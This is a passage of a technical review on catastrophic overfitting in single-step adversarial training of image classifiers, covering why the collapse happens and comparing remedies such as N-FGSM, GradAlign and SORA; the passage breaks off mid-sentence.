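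The 45% target also favors FGSM-RS, the weaker attack, because PGD-7 training can reach higher robust accuracy. With the speedups and 40 epochs, PGD-7 reached 50.69% in 68.8 minutes, while the best FGSM-RS network in the ablation reached 46.06% in about 12 minutes. Li and colleagues found a similar gap, with 46.14% for FGSM-RS and 51.74% for PGD training stopped at its best point. Wong and colleagues called FGSM-RS "as effective" as PGD training, but that holds only against the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017.

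The result has held up against that older standard. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the released networks, the FGSM-RS network had 43.21% robust accuracy, close to the PGD-7 network's 44.04% and above free adversarial training's 41.47%.

### ImageNet in twelve hours

For ImageNet, Wong and colleagues added two more techniques from the competition. They stopped applying weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to the batch normalization layers, and they resized the images progressively. The first six epochs used images resized to 160 pixels, the next six used 352 pixels, and the last three used the entire image. An epoch took 20 minutes in the first phase and 96 in the last. At the speed of the last phase, all 15 epochs would have taken 24 hours instead of 12.

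| Training of a ResNet-50 | ε | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 2/255 | 60.90% | 43.43% | 12.14 |
| Free, m = 4 | 2/255 | 64.37% | 43.28% | 52.20 |
| FGSM-RS | 4/255 | 55.45% | 30.18% | 12.14 |
| Free, m = 4 | 4/255 | 60.42% | 31.08% | 52.20 |

All runs used four consumer GPUs. FGSM-RS was more than four times as fast and about as robust, but its clean accuracy was 3.5 points lower at the smaller budget and 5 points lower at the larger one.

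Like the CIFAR-10 comparison, this one mixes the effect of the training method with that of the speedups, because free adversarial training ran without any of them. Mixed precision alone would have shortened its run to 38.76 hours. With all the speedups and about the same computation as FGSM-RS, free adversarial training reached 27% to 28% robust accuracy at ε = 4/255, compared with 30.18% for FGSM-RS. Wong and colleagues warn that they had not tuned the speedups for free adversarial training, which may need more epochs, as it did on CIFAR-10.

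### Exact verification on small networks

Some networks trained with FGSM have looked robust without being so, so surviving PGD may not convince a skeptic. Wong and colleagues therefore trained two small networks on MNIST at ε = 0.3, one with FGSM-RS and one with 40-step PGD, and computed their robustness exactly. A network with ReLU activations consists of linear pieces, so the search for an adversarial example can be written as a mixed-integer linear program. This is an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and here those variables record which activations are switched on. The solver either finds an adversarial example or proves that the image has none.

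The solver proved that no attack within ε = 0.1 could cause a misclassification on 96.8% of test images with the FGSM-RS network and 96.7% with the PGD network. PGD attacks had left 97.53% and 97.66% correctly classified, so they missed about 0.7 and 1.0 percentage points of error, respectively.

The proof covers only a third of the training budget, because at ε = 0.3 the programs were too large to solve. The evidence at ε = 0.3 is less favorable. The FGSM-RS network scored 88.77% under PGD, but Croce and Hein reduced that to 82.93% with AutoAttack, while the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues fell only from 89.62% to 88.50%. Their network is larger, which may explain part of the difference. MNIST is also unusually easy. Tramèr and colleagues point out that turning every pixel fully black or fully white makes a model about as robust as adversarial training does, and no such trick is known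 for photographs. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks are too large to verify this way, so the only evidence for FGSM-RS on those datasets comes from testing it against attacks.

### How far the conclusion reaches

Wong and colleagues concluded that "defenders don't need strong adversaries during training", and that a rough solution of the inner maximization is enough. For testing, however, they still recommend many PGD steps and several restarts. Their experiments support the claim about training for moderate budgets, short training runs and a carefully chosen step size. Even under these conditions, PGD-7 produced a more robust CIFAR-10 network with more training time.

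A random start prevents collapse only up to a certain perturbation budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained the same type of CIFAR-10 network at a range of budgets, using the recommended step of 1.25ε. FGSM from a zero start worked up to ε = 6/255, and the random start extended this only to 9/255. At 10/255, robust accuracy was 0%. Wong and colleagues had tested 8/255, the usual benchmark setting, which is just inside the working range. When training at 16/255 was stopped before the collapse, FGSM-RS reached 22.24% robust accuracy, compared with 30.65% for PGD-10 training.

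Long training with FGSM-RS is risky even at 8/255. Li and colleagues ran it with 25 random seeds for a planned 100 epochs, using a learning rate that drops in steps, and every run collapsed before epoch 70. Some runs also failed with the recommended 30 epochs and cyclic learning rate. The risk of collapse makes it hard to close the gap with PGD by training longer, although runs that lasted past the first drop in the learning rate were more robust just before they collapsed than networks trained on the short schedule.

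FGSM-RS remains a standard baseline. *SORA* (2026), which introduces a newer one-step method, compares against it and follows the training setup of Wong and colleagues. In the 100-epoch runs of Pan and Yao, who kept the best version of each network, FGSM-RS averaged 43.09% accuracy under AutoAttack, and FGSM from a zero start averaged 37.28%. The standard deviation over three seeds was 5.33 points for FGSM-RS and 0.17 for free adversarial training.

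## Why one-step training suddenly collapses

A network headed for catastrophic overfitting usually trains normally until just before it happens. Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded one collapse in detail, using FGSM from a zero start to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. For more than 20 epochs, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so a single step was finding perturbations almost as damaging as PGD's. Around epoch 23, this changed within one epoch:

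| Measured on test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

FGSM accuracy doubled while PGD accuracy fell to near zero, so the collapse looks like a large improvement to anyone who monitors only the training attack. It can happen even faster than the table suggests. Lin, Yu and Liu (2024) tracked an FGSM-RS run at ε = 16/255 after each weight update in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, and robust accuracy fell from its peak to nearly zero within 18 updates.

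Overfitting usually means that a network does well on its training images but badly on new ones. Here, FGSM accuracy rises on the test images too, so Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, describe the collapse as overfitting to a weak attack rather than to the dataset. They also saw it with a one-step version of DeepFool, an attack that aims for the nearest decision boundary, so it is not specific to FGSM. The collapse can also occur with more than one step. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found it in free adversarial training and PGD-2 training, at larger perturbation budgets than in FGSM training.

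### Gradient alignment

FGSM finds the best perturbation if the loss is linear inside the budget, which means that the input gradient is the same everywhere in it. Gradient alignment measures how close a network comes to this:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\;\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

Here η is a random perturbation with entries drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. A value of 1 means the two gradients point the same way. At 0.05 they are almost perpendicular, so the gradient at the image barely indicates which direction raises the loss a short distance away. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations fell at the same moment.

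An untrained ResNet-18 has a gradient alignment of about 0.85. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that alignment is at least 0.5 for a randomly initialized network with one convolutional layer, if the network has enough filters and the image has enough patches. FGSM training works at first because the network starts out nearly linear around each image and becomes strongly nonlinear only through training.

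### A one-dimensional example

Suppose that an image has a single pixel value, that the budget is 8 levels, and that a shift of δ raises the loss by

$$G(\delta) = \delta - \frac{\delta^2}{8}$$

The slope at δ = 0 is 1, so FGSM takes the full step to δ = 8, where the linear approximation predicts a gain of 8. The actual gain there is 8 − 64/8 = 0. The largest possible gain within the budget is 4 − 16/8 = 2, at δ = 4. PGD with steps of 2 moves to δ = 2 and then to δ = 4, where it stops because the slope is zero.

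Tramèr and colleagues described this bent loss surface. Training on the FGSM example does not correct the network's weakness at δ = 4, because that perturbation never appears in the training data.

Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, found the same thing in real networks. A network still classified a picture of a dog correctly after the full FGSM step, but misclassified it after a shorter step in the same direction. They called this decision boundary distortion and measured it by testing 100 points along the FGSM direction for each image. In a 200-epoch FGSM-RS run, distortion appeared at epoch 22, just as PGD accuracy collapsed. It disappeared around epoch 45 and robustness returned. Around epoch 72 the distortion came back, and the network never recovered. Networks trained with PGD-2 or TRADES never showed distortion.

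### The dispute over the random start

If a curved loss is the problem, it is not obvious why a random start should help. Wong and colleagues attributed the benefit to more varied perturbations. They argued that the training examples have to cover the whole perturbation budget, whereas FGSM from a zero start shifts every pixel value by exactly −ε or ε, except where the gradient is zero.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by removing the variety from PGD's perturbations. They trained with PGD-10 but moved every finished perturbation to a corner of the budget, where each value is −ε or ε. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10. Training therefore doesn't need examples from the interior if the attack chooses its corners well. The budget around a CIFAR-10 image has 2³⁰⁷² corners, and PGD takes several steps to choose among them, while FGSM takes a single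 step.

Their own explanation was that the random start makes the perturbation shorter. They proved that, for a step size α between 0 and 2ε and an image with d pixel values, the average length of an FGSM-RS perturbation is at most

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|_2^2} \;=\; \sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\epsilon^2}{3}}$$

where ‖δ‖₂ is the ordinary Euclidean length. With the recommended α = 1.25ε, the right-hand side is 0.89ε√d, which at ε = 8/255 corresponds to shifting every value by about 7 levels instead of 8. With α = 2ε it is ε√d, the same as for plain FGSM, and this is the step size at which FGSM-RS fails.

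Length matters because the error of a linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the distance. If the random start only shortens the perturbation, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 should do equally well. With early stopping and five random seeds per method, it did about as well, reaching 45.35% compared with 45.60% for FGSM-RS and 36.35% for FGSM with the full step.

The one-dimensional example is consistent with both explanations. A step of 7 from zero gives a gain of 0.875, which reveals the weakness. With a random start and a step of 10, three eighths of the starts reveal it, because starts between −8 and −2 end between 2 and 8, where the gain is positive. With a random start and a step of 16, none of the starts reveal it.

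Two years later, *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) showed that shortness cannot be the whole explanation. Its method adds random noise of up to 2ε to each image, takes a full FGSM step from there, and does not clip the result. If the noise and the step are unrelated, the typical shift at ε = 8/255 is about 12 levels, well above FGSM's 8, yet training did not collapse. Without the noise, a longer step ended at 0% robust accuracy. With noise of up to 8 levels, a step of 10 levels gave 49.68%, but a step of 12 gave 0%. Shortening the perturbation is one way to postpone the collapse, but long perturbations can be safe if they contain enough noise. De Jorge and colleagues found that the noise left the loss surface smooth, which suggests that it acts directly on the network's curvature.

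Li and colleagues proposed a third explanation after measuring robustness every ten minibatches, whereas most researchers measured it once per epoch. They compared two FGSM-RS runs, one that ended well and one that collapsed. The successful run had also lost its robustness suddenly, but it recovered within a few minibatches. They concluded that the random start mainly helps the network recover from collapses, rather than preventing them, because some random starts still lead to a useful attack direction. Such starts become less likely as training goes on and the learning rate falls.

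To check this, they removed the random start and gave the network another way to recover. Whenever robust accuracy on held-out images dropped suddenly, they trained with PGD for a few minibatches and then returned to plain FGSM. The network collapsed several times but recovered each time and ended up robust. When they put the random start back, there were far fewer collapses, so the random start also seems to prevent some of them. The other two explanations, which concern how the collapse begins, could therefore still be correct.

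Whichever of these explanations is right, the random start does not reliably prevent collapse. FGSM-RS still fails on CIFAR-10 at ε = 10/255, and the evidence on ImageNet conflicts. At ε = 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw FGSM-RS collapse after three epochs, while plain FGSM did not. De Jorge and colleagues saw the opposite, with 16.49% robust accuracy for FGSM-RS and 0.08% for FGSM. ImageNet runs take a lot of compute, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat theirs over several seeds, so chance may explain the difference.

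### How a single filter can do it

Andriushchenko and Flammarion looked for the source of the curvature in a network small enough to inspect, with one convolutional layer and four filters. Trained on FGSM examples at ε = 10/255, it collapsed just as the ResNet did. One of its filters had turned into a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that compares each pixel with its neighbors and so responds weakly to smooth areas but strongly to pixel noise. This filter's weights kept growing until the end of training, unlike those of the other three. Setting it to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its level before the collapse.

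The ReLU activation turns this sensitivity to noise into curvature. A patch of the image contributes to the input gradient only if the filter's output on it is positive. For a network with one filter, the alignment between the gradients at x and x + η is

$$\cos = \frac{\sum_i u_i^2\,a_i\,b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2\,a_i\;\cdot\;\sum_i u_i^2\,b_i}}$$

where u_i is the weight that the network gives to patch i, a_i is 1 if the filter is active on that patch of the original image and 0 otherwise, and b_i is the same for the noisy image. On unaltered images the Laplace filter's output was mostly negative, so few patches were active. With a little noise, nearly half of them were. Suppose that all patches have equal weight and that 4 of 100 are active without noise, 50 with noise, and 2 in both cases. The cosine is then 2/√(4 × 50), or 0.14. An ordinary filter's output barely changes with the noise,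 so the same patches stay active and the cosine stays near 1.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find a filter like this in deep networks. He, Li and colleagues came close to finding one in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2023). They ranked the channels in the first layer of a collapsed ResNet-18 by how much their output varied, and removed the most variable one. FGSM accuracy fell from 99.3% to 13.0%, while clean accuracy changed by only 0.4 points. In a network that had not collapsed, removing the top channel lowered FGSM accuracy by 2.6 points. The channels with the most variable output also tended to respond to fine detail, as the Laplace filter does. Removing the channel did not restore robustness by itself, but after a little more training the network withstood PGD again for some epochs.

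### Reading the label from the perturbation

Curvature explains why FGSM stops finding weaknesses, but not why a collapsed network often classifies FGSM examples better than unaltered images. He and colleagues suspected that the network was using the perturbation as a clue to the label, much like the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues had described.

He and colleagues gave every image a random label and computed the FGSM perturbation for that label. The perturbation is supposed to make the given label less likely, so a normal network should predict it less than 10% of the time. After a collapse, the network predicted the random label more than 90% of the time at ε = 16/255 and about 40% of the time at ε = 8/255. The perturbation depends on the network's own weights, so the network has in effect learned to recognize its own output, which the researchers call self-fitting. If this explanation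 is right, a larger perturbation budget should make the collapse more severe because it allows a stronger signal, and the two figures are consistent with that.

### A feedback loop

A one-step attack sometimes lowers the loss instead of raising it, which is easy to detect. Lin and colleagues call the resulting adversarial examples abnormal. In their run at ε = 16/255, a few such examples existed well before the collapse. Their number rose 19-fold in the epoch of the collapse, and one epoch later it was 66 times the pre-collapse level.

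Lin and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which abnormal examples appear where the loss surface is already curved, training on them curves it further, and the next attack produces more of them. The network's outputs on abnormal examples became erratic one epoch before its outputs on normal ones, which fits this order of events. But leaving abnormal examples out of training only delayed the collapse, so they seem to speed up a process that something else starts.

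Other papers report related signs in the training loss. *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (Vivek and Babu, 2020) tracked the ratio of the loss on adversarial examples to the loss on clean images. In one-step training on MNIST, the ratio first rose and then fell quickly. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) reports that most adversarial examples had losses between 1 and 3.5 early in FGSM-RS training, and that the number with losses below 0.5 grew steadily until the collapse. The risk of collapse also depends on the training images. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022), networks trained only on images with large input gradients collapsed first as the step size increased, while those trained on images with small gradients were less likely to collapse.

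### Collapse as a shortcut

All of this evidence comes from watching networks collapse, which makes it hard to separate causes from symptoms. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, instead tried to cause a collapse. They added a faint, class-specific pattern to every CIFAR-10 image and trained with FGSM at ε = 4/255 and 6/255, budgets at which training on the original images is stable.

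The result depended on the pattern's strength β. When β was much smaller than ε, the network did not use the pattern and trained as usual. When β was much larger, the pattern alone was enough to classify the images robustly. Training collapsed when β was close to ε. At that strength, the pattern is easy to learn and helps classify the images, but an attacker can damage it, so a robust network has to combine it with the content of the photograph.

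Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested the networks on images without patterns and images with the patterns of other classes to see what they had learned. With β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255, a PGD-trained network used both the pattern and the photograph. The FGSM-trained network also used both until about epoch 8, but after its collapse it relied on the pattern alone, as a network with ordinary training does.

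They also measured curvature during training, as the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the image. Curvature rose steeply at first with both attacks. It then leveled off with PGD, which can follow a curved loss and so penalize the curvature, but kept rising with FGSM and ended 100 times higher. To find out why curvature rose, they removed from the photographs whatever overlapped with the patterns, so that the network no longer needed to combine the two. Curvature then stayed low, and training did not collapse at any setting they tried.

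On this explanation, learning robustly from several kinds of features makes the network more curved, the curvature eventually defeats FGSM, and without an effective attack the network drops the hard features and keeps the easy ones. This is the best-supported causal account because it rests on interventions as well as correlations. However, the patterns are artificial. Curvature followed the same course on unmodified CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, but that is again only an observation.

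If features in the data cause the collapse, removing the right ones should prevent it. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues filtered the fine detail out of CIFAR-10 images, FGSM training at ε = 8/255 reached 47.0% robust accuracy instead of 0.0%, close to PGD's 49.7%. At ε = 16/255, robust accuracy was still 0.0% with filtering. Fine detail, which the Laplace filter also picks up, is therefore only part of the explanation.

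### Two accounts from 2026

*SORA* calls the problem "epsilon overfitting", in which the network adapts to one particular step size. A network that had collapsed after training at ε = 8/255 had low FGSM accuracy with a step of 2/255 and high accuracy with a step of 6/255. Negative steps, which go against the gradient, should make an image easier to classify, but accuracy was high at −2/255 and low at −6/255. If this explanation is right, varying the step size during training should prevent the collapse, and the SORA method is built on that idea.

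*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor. In a backdoor attack, an attacker plants training images that contain a small pattern, called a trigger, so that the trained model gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever the trigger is present. Zhao and colleagues propose that FGSM perturbations generated from a collapsed network contain a weak trigger for each class, which the network processes through a separate pathway. They predict that suppressing the triggers will prevent the collapse and that methods for removing backdoors will reverse it.

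Both predictions were at least partly correct. When training penalized the component shared by perturbations of the same class, an FGSM-RS network trained at ε = 16/255 finished with 21.00% accuracy under PGD-50 instead of 0.00%. Fine-tuning a collapsed network on clean images for one epoch also reversed the collapse, though the collapse tended to return. Collapsed networks also had some weights far from their layer's average, and penalizing those outliers kept training stable.

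The evidence for the triggers themselves is weaker. Perturbations for different classes formed separate groups before the collapse but overlapped completely afterward. If they carried class triggers, they should still have differed by class. Zhao and colleagues answer that the trigger is only a small part of each perturbation, but this also makes their claim harder to test.

### Which accounts fit together

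Most of these accounts describe different stages of the same process. The feature account explains why the network becomes curved, and gradient alignment measures that curvature. Abnormal examples accelerate the change. The self-fitting and backdoor accounts are nearly the same idea, and both describe what the network relies on once FGSM no longer works. The timing supports this order. In a run described in *SORA*, gradient alignment began to fall about 50 updates before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated, and the share of abnormal examples changed later than gradient alignment.

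Researchers disagree about whether FGSM fails because of its step size or its direction. Kim and colleagues blame the fixed step size, and *SORA* also attributes the failure mainly to it. Kim and colleagues proposed searching along the FGSM direction for the shortest step that fools the network. This would be enough if step size were the whole problem, but de Jorge and colleagues found that it did not prevent the collapse in every setting they tried. The near-perpendicular gradients in collapsed networks also suggest that the direction becomes unreliable. The one-dimensional example cannot show this because it has only two directions, up and down.

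Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call the perturbations after a collapse meaningless, whereas He and colleagues say they encode the label. Both can be true. The perturbations no longer point toward the features that distinguish classes, so they are useless as attacks, but the network can still predict a label from them.

### Robust overfitting

Multi-step training has a slower problem called robust overfitting, which *Subspace Adversarial Training* (2021) addresses together with the collapse. As PGD training continues, robust accuracy improves on the training images but gradually declines on the test images. This is ordinary overfitting, since the network memorizes how to resist attacks on particular images. In catastrophic overfitting, PGD accuracy falls to zero within an epoch, even on the training images.

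Preventing a sudden collapse does not prevent a smaller decline in robust accuracy during long training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with FGSM and their GradAlign regularizer, which keeps gradient alignment high, for up to 200 epochs without a collapse, but robust accuracy on test images declined slightly when they trained for more than 30 epochs. De Jorge and colleagues also saw a decline without a collapse when they trained their noise-based method on a long schedule. Even a one-step method that never collapses may therefore need early stopping.

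## Ways to prevent the collapse

FGSM training works as long as the loss stays nearly linear inside the perturbation budget. A remedy can keep the loss nearly linear, find perturbations that remain effective when it is not, or reverse the collapse once it starts. It must also add little computation, because FGSM training takes two forward-backward passes per update and PGD-2 takes only three. A one-step method that needs much more than one extra pass loses its advantage over PGD-2.

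### More noise and no clipping

The simplest remedy is N-FGSM, the noise-based method of de Jorge and colleagues. It computes each training example as

$$x' = x + \eta, \qquad x_{\mathrm{adv}} = x' + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y)\big)$$

where the entries of η are uniform between −k and k. The defaults are k = 2ε and α = ε. In FGSM-RS, the noise is part of the attack, so the noise and the gradient step have to share one budget. De Jorge and colleagues treat the noise as data augmentation, like random cropping, so they neither limit it to the budget nor clip the result.

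Clipping would do harm here because it would cancel much of the gradient step. Suppose that ε and the step are both 8 levels, the noise spans ±16 levels, and the gradient is positive. If the noise has already raised a pixel value by 8 or more, clipping sets the shift to +8 with or without the step, so the step contributes nothing. This happens to a quarter of the values, and on average only 4 of the step's 8 levels survive. The clipped examples are therefore closer to random noise than to an attack. In de Jorge and colleagues' experiments, clipping lowered robust accuracy, and the drop grew with the amount of noise.

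Drawing random numbers takes almost no time, so N-FGSM is as fast as FGSM. It matched or exceeded the robust accuracy of GradAlign with a third of the computation. Its drawback is that k and α have to be chosen carefully. Too little noise doesn't prevent the collapse, and the right amount depends on the dataset.

### Penalizing a curved loss

Noise seems to smooth the loss surface as a side effect. GradAlign, the regularizer of Andriushchenko and Flammarion, does so directly by adding a penalty for misaligned gradients to the training loss:

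$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) + \lambda\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\;\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

The cosine is the gradient alignment, with η drawn from inside the budget, so the penalty ignores the gradients' lengths.

GradAlign prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 even at ε = 32/255, and clean accuracy stayed level with PGD-10 training. It also prevented the collapse in PGD-2 training at ε = 16/255. But its penalty is computed from gradients, so updating the weights requires differentiating through a backward pass. Training therefore took about three times as long as with FGSM, or roughly as long as with PGD-5. The extra time brings no benefit at small budgets. All the methods that Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared did about equally well on CIFAR-10 up to ε = 6/255, and on ImageNet plain FGSM did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255.

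ELLE (Efficient Local Linearity Enforcement) avoids the double differentiation by using only loss values. It picks two random points a and b inside the budget and a random point c = (1 − t)a + tb on the line between them, and adds a multiple of

$$\Big(L(c) - (1-t)\,L(a) - t\,L(b)\Big)^2$$

The penalty is zero when the loss is linear. In the one-dimensional example from the previous section, shifts of 0, 4 and 8 raise the loss by 0, 2 and 0. The loss at the midpoint is therefore 2 above the straight line between the endpoints, and the penalty is 4.

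Evaluating three extra points takes memory. *SORA* reports that ELLE used three times as much memory as the SORA method and took twice as long. The penalty also has no upper limit. On wide networks it reached values around 10²⁰ and caused numerical overflow, and a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100 ended with 2.17% clean accuracy.

AAER is the regularizer that Lin and colleagues built on their finding about abnormal adversarial examples, the ones that lower the loss instead of raising it. If n of the m examples in a minibatch are abnormal, the penalty is

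$$\lambda_1\,\frac{n}{m}\,\Big[\lambda_2\, C + \lambda_3 \max(A - N,\, 0)\Big]$$

C is the average amount by which the attack lowers the loss on the abnormal examples. A is the average squared change the attack causes in their logits, and N is the same quantity for the normal examples. FGSM training already makes the forward passes needed to compute all three, so AAER adds almost no time.

AAER's weaknesses are that it has three weights to set and does nothing until abnormal examples appear. The SORA paper tested it on top of N-FGSM with two network types on TissueMNIST, a set of grayscale images of kidney cells. Adding AAER left the scores unchanged to two decimals, presumably because the penalty never became active.

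### Starting from an old perturbation

FGSM-PGI replaces the random start with a perturbation from earlier in training, much as ATTA does, and adds a penalty that ties the two ends of the attack together:

$$\delta = \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta_{\mathrm{old}} + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta_{\mathrm{old}}, y)),\,-\epsilon,\,\epsilon\big)$$

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) + \lambda\,\big\|f(x+\delta) - f(x+\delta_{\mathrm{old}})\big\|_2^2$$

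Here f gives the network's outputs. Reusing perturbations, as ATTA does, strengthens the single step, but the program must again store one perturbation for every training image. ATAS, a successor to ATTA that also stores data for every image, needed too much memory to run on Tiny ImageNet (100,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels) with an RTX 4090 GPU.

The penalty may also carry a risk. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) tested a penalty that compared the network's output on the adversarial example with its output at the attack's random starting point, and found that this destroyed robustness. The network learned to flatten the loss in exactly the direction the attack uses. Comparing with the output on the clean image avoided the problem. FGSM-PGI also compares with the output at the attack's starting point, yet it does well, so starting from the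 old perturbation may make the penalty safer than starting at random.

LIET also changes the starting perturbation, by removing label information from it. This targets the self-fitting described by He and colleagues, in which a collapsed network predicts the label from the perturbation. Pan counts both LIET and FGSM-PGI among the strongest one-step methods.

### Changing the norm of the attack

FGSM moves every pixel value by the same amount, whether its gradient is large or nearly zero. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, blame the collapse on this rule when only a few pixel values have large gradients. They replace the ℓ∞ norm with an ℓp norm, for which the best single step under a linear loss is

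$$\delta_i = \epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{q-1}, \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q}=1$$

With p = 2, the perturbation is proportional to the gradient, and as p grows, it approaches the FGSM perturbation. If two pixel values have gradients of 8 and 1, the ratio of their shifts is 8 to 1 at p = 2, 2 to 1 at p = 4, and 1 to 1 under FGSM.

In tests on CIFAR-10 with fixed values of p, those of 32 and above gave good robustness at first but led to a collapse, while low values were stable but less robust. Mehouachi and Jabari therefore let the gradient decide. They measure how many pixel values matter with a version of the participation ratio, a quantity from quantum mechanics:

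$$\mathrm{PR}_1 = \left(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\right)^2$$

This equals 1 if a single value has all the gradient and d if all d values have equally large gradients. The method uses a lower p when the ratio is low. A rough argument in the paper matches the length of an ℓp perturbation to this effective number of dimensions, which suggests

$$p \approx \frac{2}{1-\ln \mathrm{PR}_1/\ln d}$$

If 1,000 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values matter, p is about 14.

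The method needs no noise or penalty and adds only a few operations on a gradient that FGSM already computes. However, a lower p also shortens the perturbation. Its Euclidean length is at most 78% of FGSM's at p = 32 and less than 2% at p = 2. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had already postponed the collapse by cutting FGSM's step to 7/8 of its length, so some of the benefit may come from weaker attacks rather than a better choice of pixels.

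### Smaller budgets for uncertain images

All of these methods give every image in a minibatch the same budget. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of varying it in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*. They sorted the 128 images of each CIFAR-10 minibatch by the network's confidence in the correct class, split them into four groups, and doubled the budget of one group to 16/255. Training collapsed when they did this to the images with the lowest confidence, most of which the network misclassified, but not when they did it to those with the highest.

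With a finer split into 32 groups, lowering the perturbation budget of the four least confident images to 4/255 raised clean accuracy by 1.06 points and accuracy under PGD by 0.47. The proposed explanation is that attacking an image the network already gets wrong mainly reinforces the error.

Their method, DDG, sets the budget of each image by its rank r_i in the minibatch, counted from the least confident:

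$$\epsilon_i = \epsilon + \kappa\big[\tanh(r_i-\tau_1) - \tanh(\tau_2-r_i)\big]$$

With the default κ = 2/255, τ₁ = 8 and τ₂ = 120, about eight images get 4/255, about eight get 12/255, and the rest keep 8/255. DDG also changes the labels of misclassified images, adding weight to the correct class and subtracting 1/C from the most probable wrong class, where C is the number of classes. A third component penalizes the change in output between the start and the end of the attack, as FGSM-PGI does. Training still uses a single attack step, and Zhao and colleagues put the computation it needs at about a tenth of what the ten-step methods they compared need.

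On CIFAR-10, DDG reached 59.33% accuracy under PGD-50, five points above FGSM-PGI, but 48.08% under the stronger AutoAttack, half a point below FGSM-PGI. Zhao and colleagues' ablation suggests that the label change contributes to the gap between the two results. Removing it lowered accuracy under PGD-10 from 60.44% to 58.21% but raised accuracy under C&W, an attack that works on the difference between logits, from 49.86% to 50.87%. The new labels apparently make the network harder to attack through the cross-entropy loss without making it more robust overall. The finding about low-confidence images doesn't depend on these scores and may prove more useful than the method.

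### Resetting the weights

Pan's remedy of November 2026 leaves the attack alone and repairs the network. Many training programs keep a running average of the weights,

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar\theta + 0.0005\,\theta$$

Pan saved the current and averaged weights every 100 updates during FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Within 100 updates, the current weights' accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while the averaged weights stayed between 44% and 46% throughout. Pan then interpolated linearly from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. Along this line, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, but robust accuracy fell by about three quarters. Minimizing the training loss therefore does almost nothing to bring the weights back to the robust ones once they have drifted away.

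The method measures accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images after every epoch. If accuracy has dropped too far below its best value, the method replaces θ with the average and continues training. It does this at most five times, at least three epochs apart. The PGD check adds no computation if training already includes one to select the best epoch. Otherwise, testing 1,000 images takes about 11,000 passes, compared with roughly 100,000 for an epoch of FGSM training.

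Resetting does not prevent plain FGSM training from collapsing, because the weights drift steadily in one direction and their average eventually follows. Pan therefore had to design a base method whose average weights stay robust. This method penalizes differences between the model's outputs on clean and adversarial images and needs three forward passes per update. Half of its CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, but none of the four runs with resets did, and their average accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45%.

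### SORA: adapting the step to the curvature

If a fixed step overshoots the worst point inside the perturbation budget, the training program could measure the loss curvature and shorten the step. SORA (ICML 2026) does this with information that FGSM training normally discards.

The first backward pass gives the image gradient g for the attack. The second computes the weight update, and extending it by one more layer also gives the image gradient g′ at the adversarial example, as in free adversarial training. SORA uses the cosine between g and g′, called PertAlign, as a warning sign of collapse. PertAlign is near 1 when the loss is close to linear along the attack and drops toward zero in a collapse.

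For a small step α, a Taylor expansion gives

$$1 - \cos(g, g') \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\left\|\frac{(Hp)_{\perp}}{\|g\|_2}\right\|_2^2$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, p = sign(g) is the direction of the attack, and ⊥ marks the part of Hp at right angles to g. Gradient alignment measures curvature in a random direction, while PertAlign measures it in the direction that the attack takes, where it is usually greater. In one FGSM run, PertAlign gave the same warning of about 50 updates as gradient alignment, but without extra passes. It could also make other remedies cheaper. In Li and colleagues' recovery method, for example, checking for drops in robust accuracy took more time than anything else.

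The same two gradients give the length of the step. Along p, the loss is approximately

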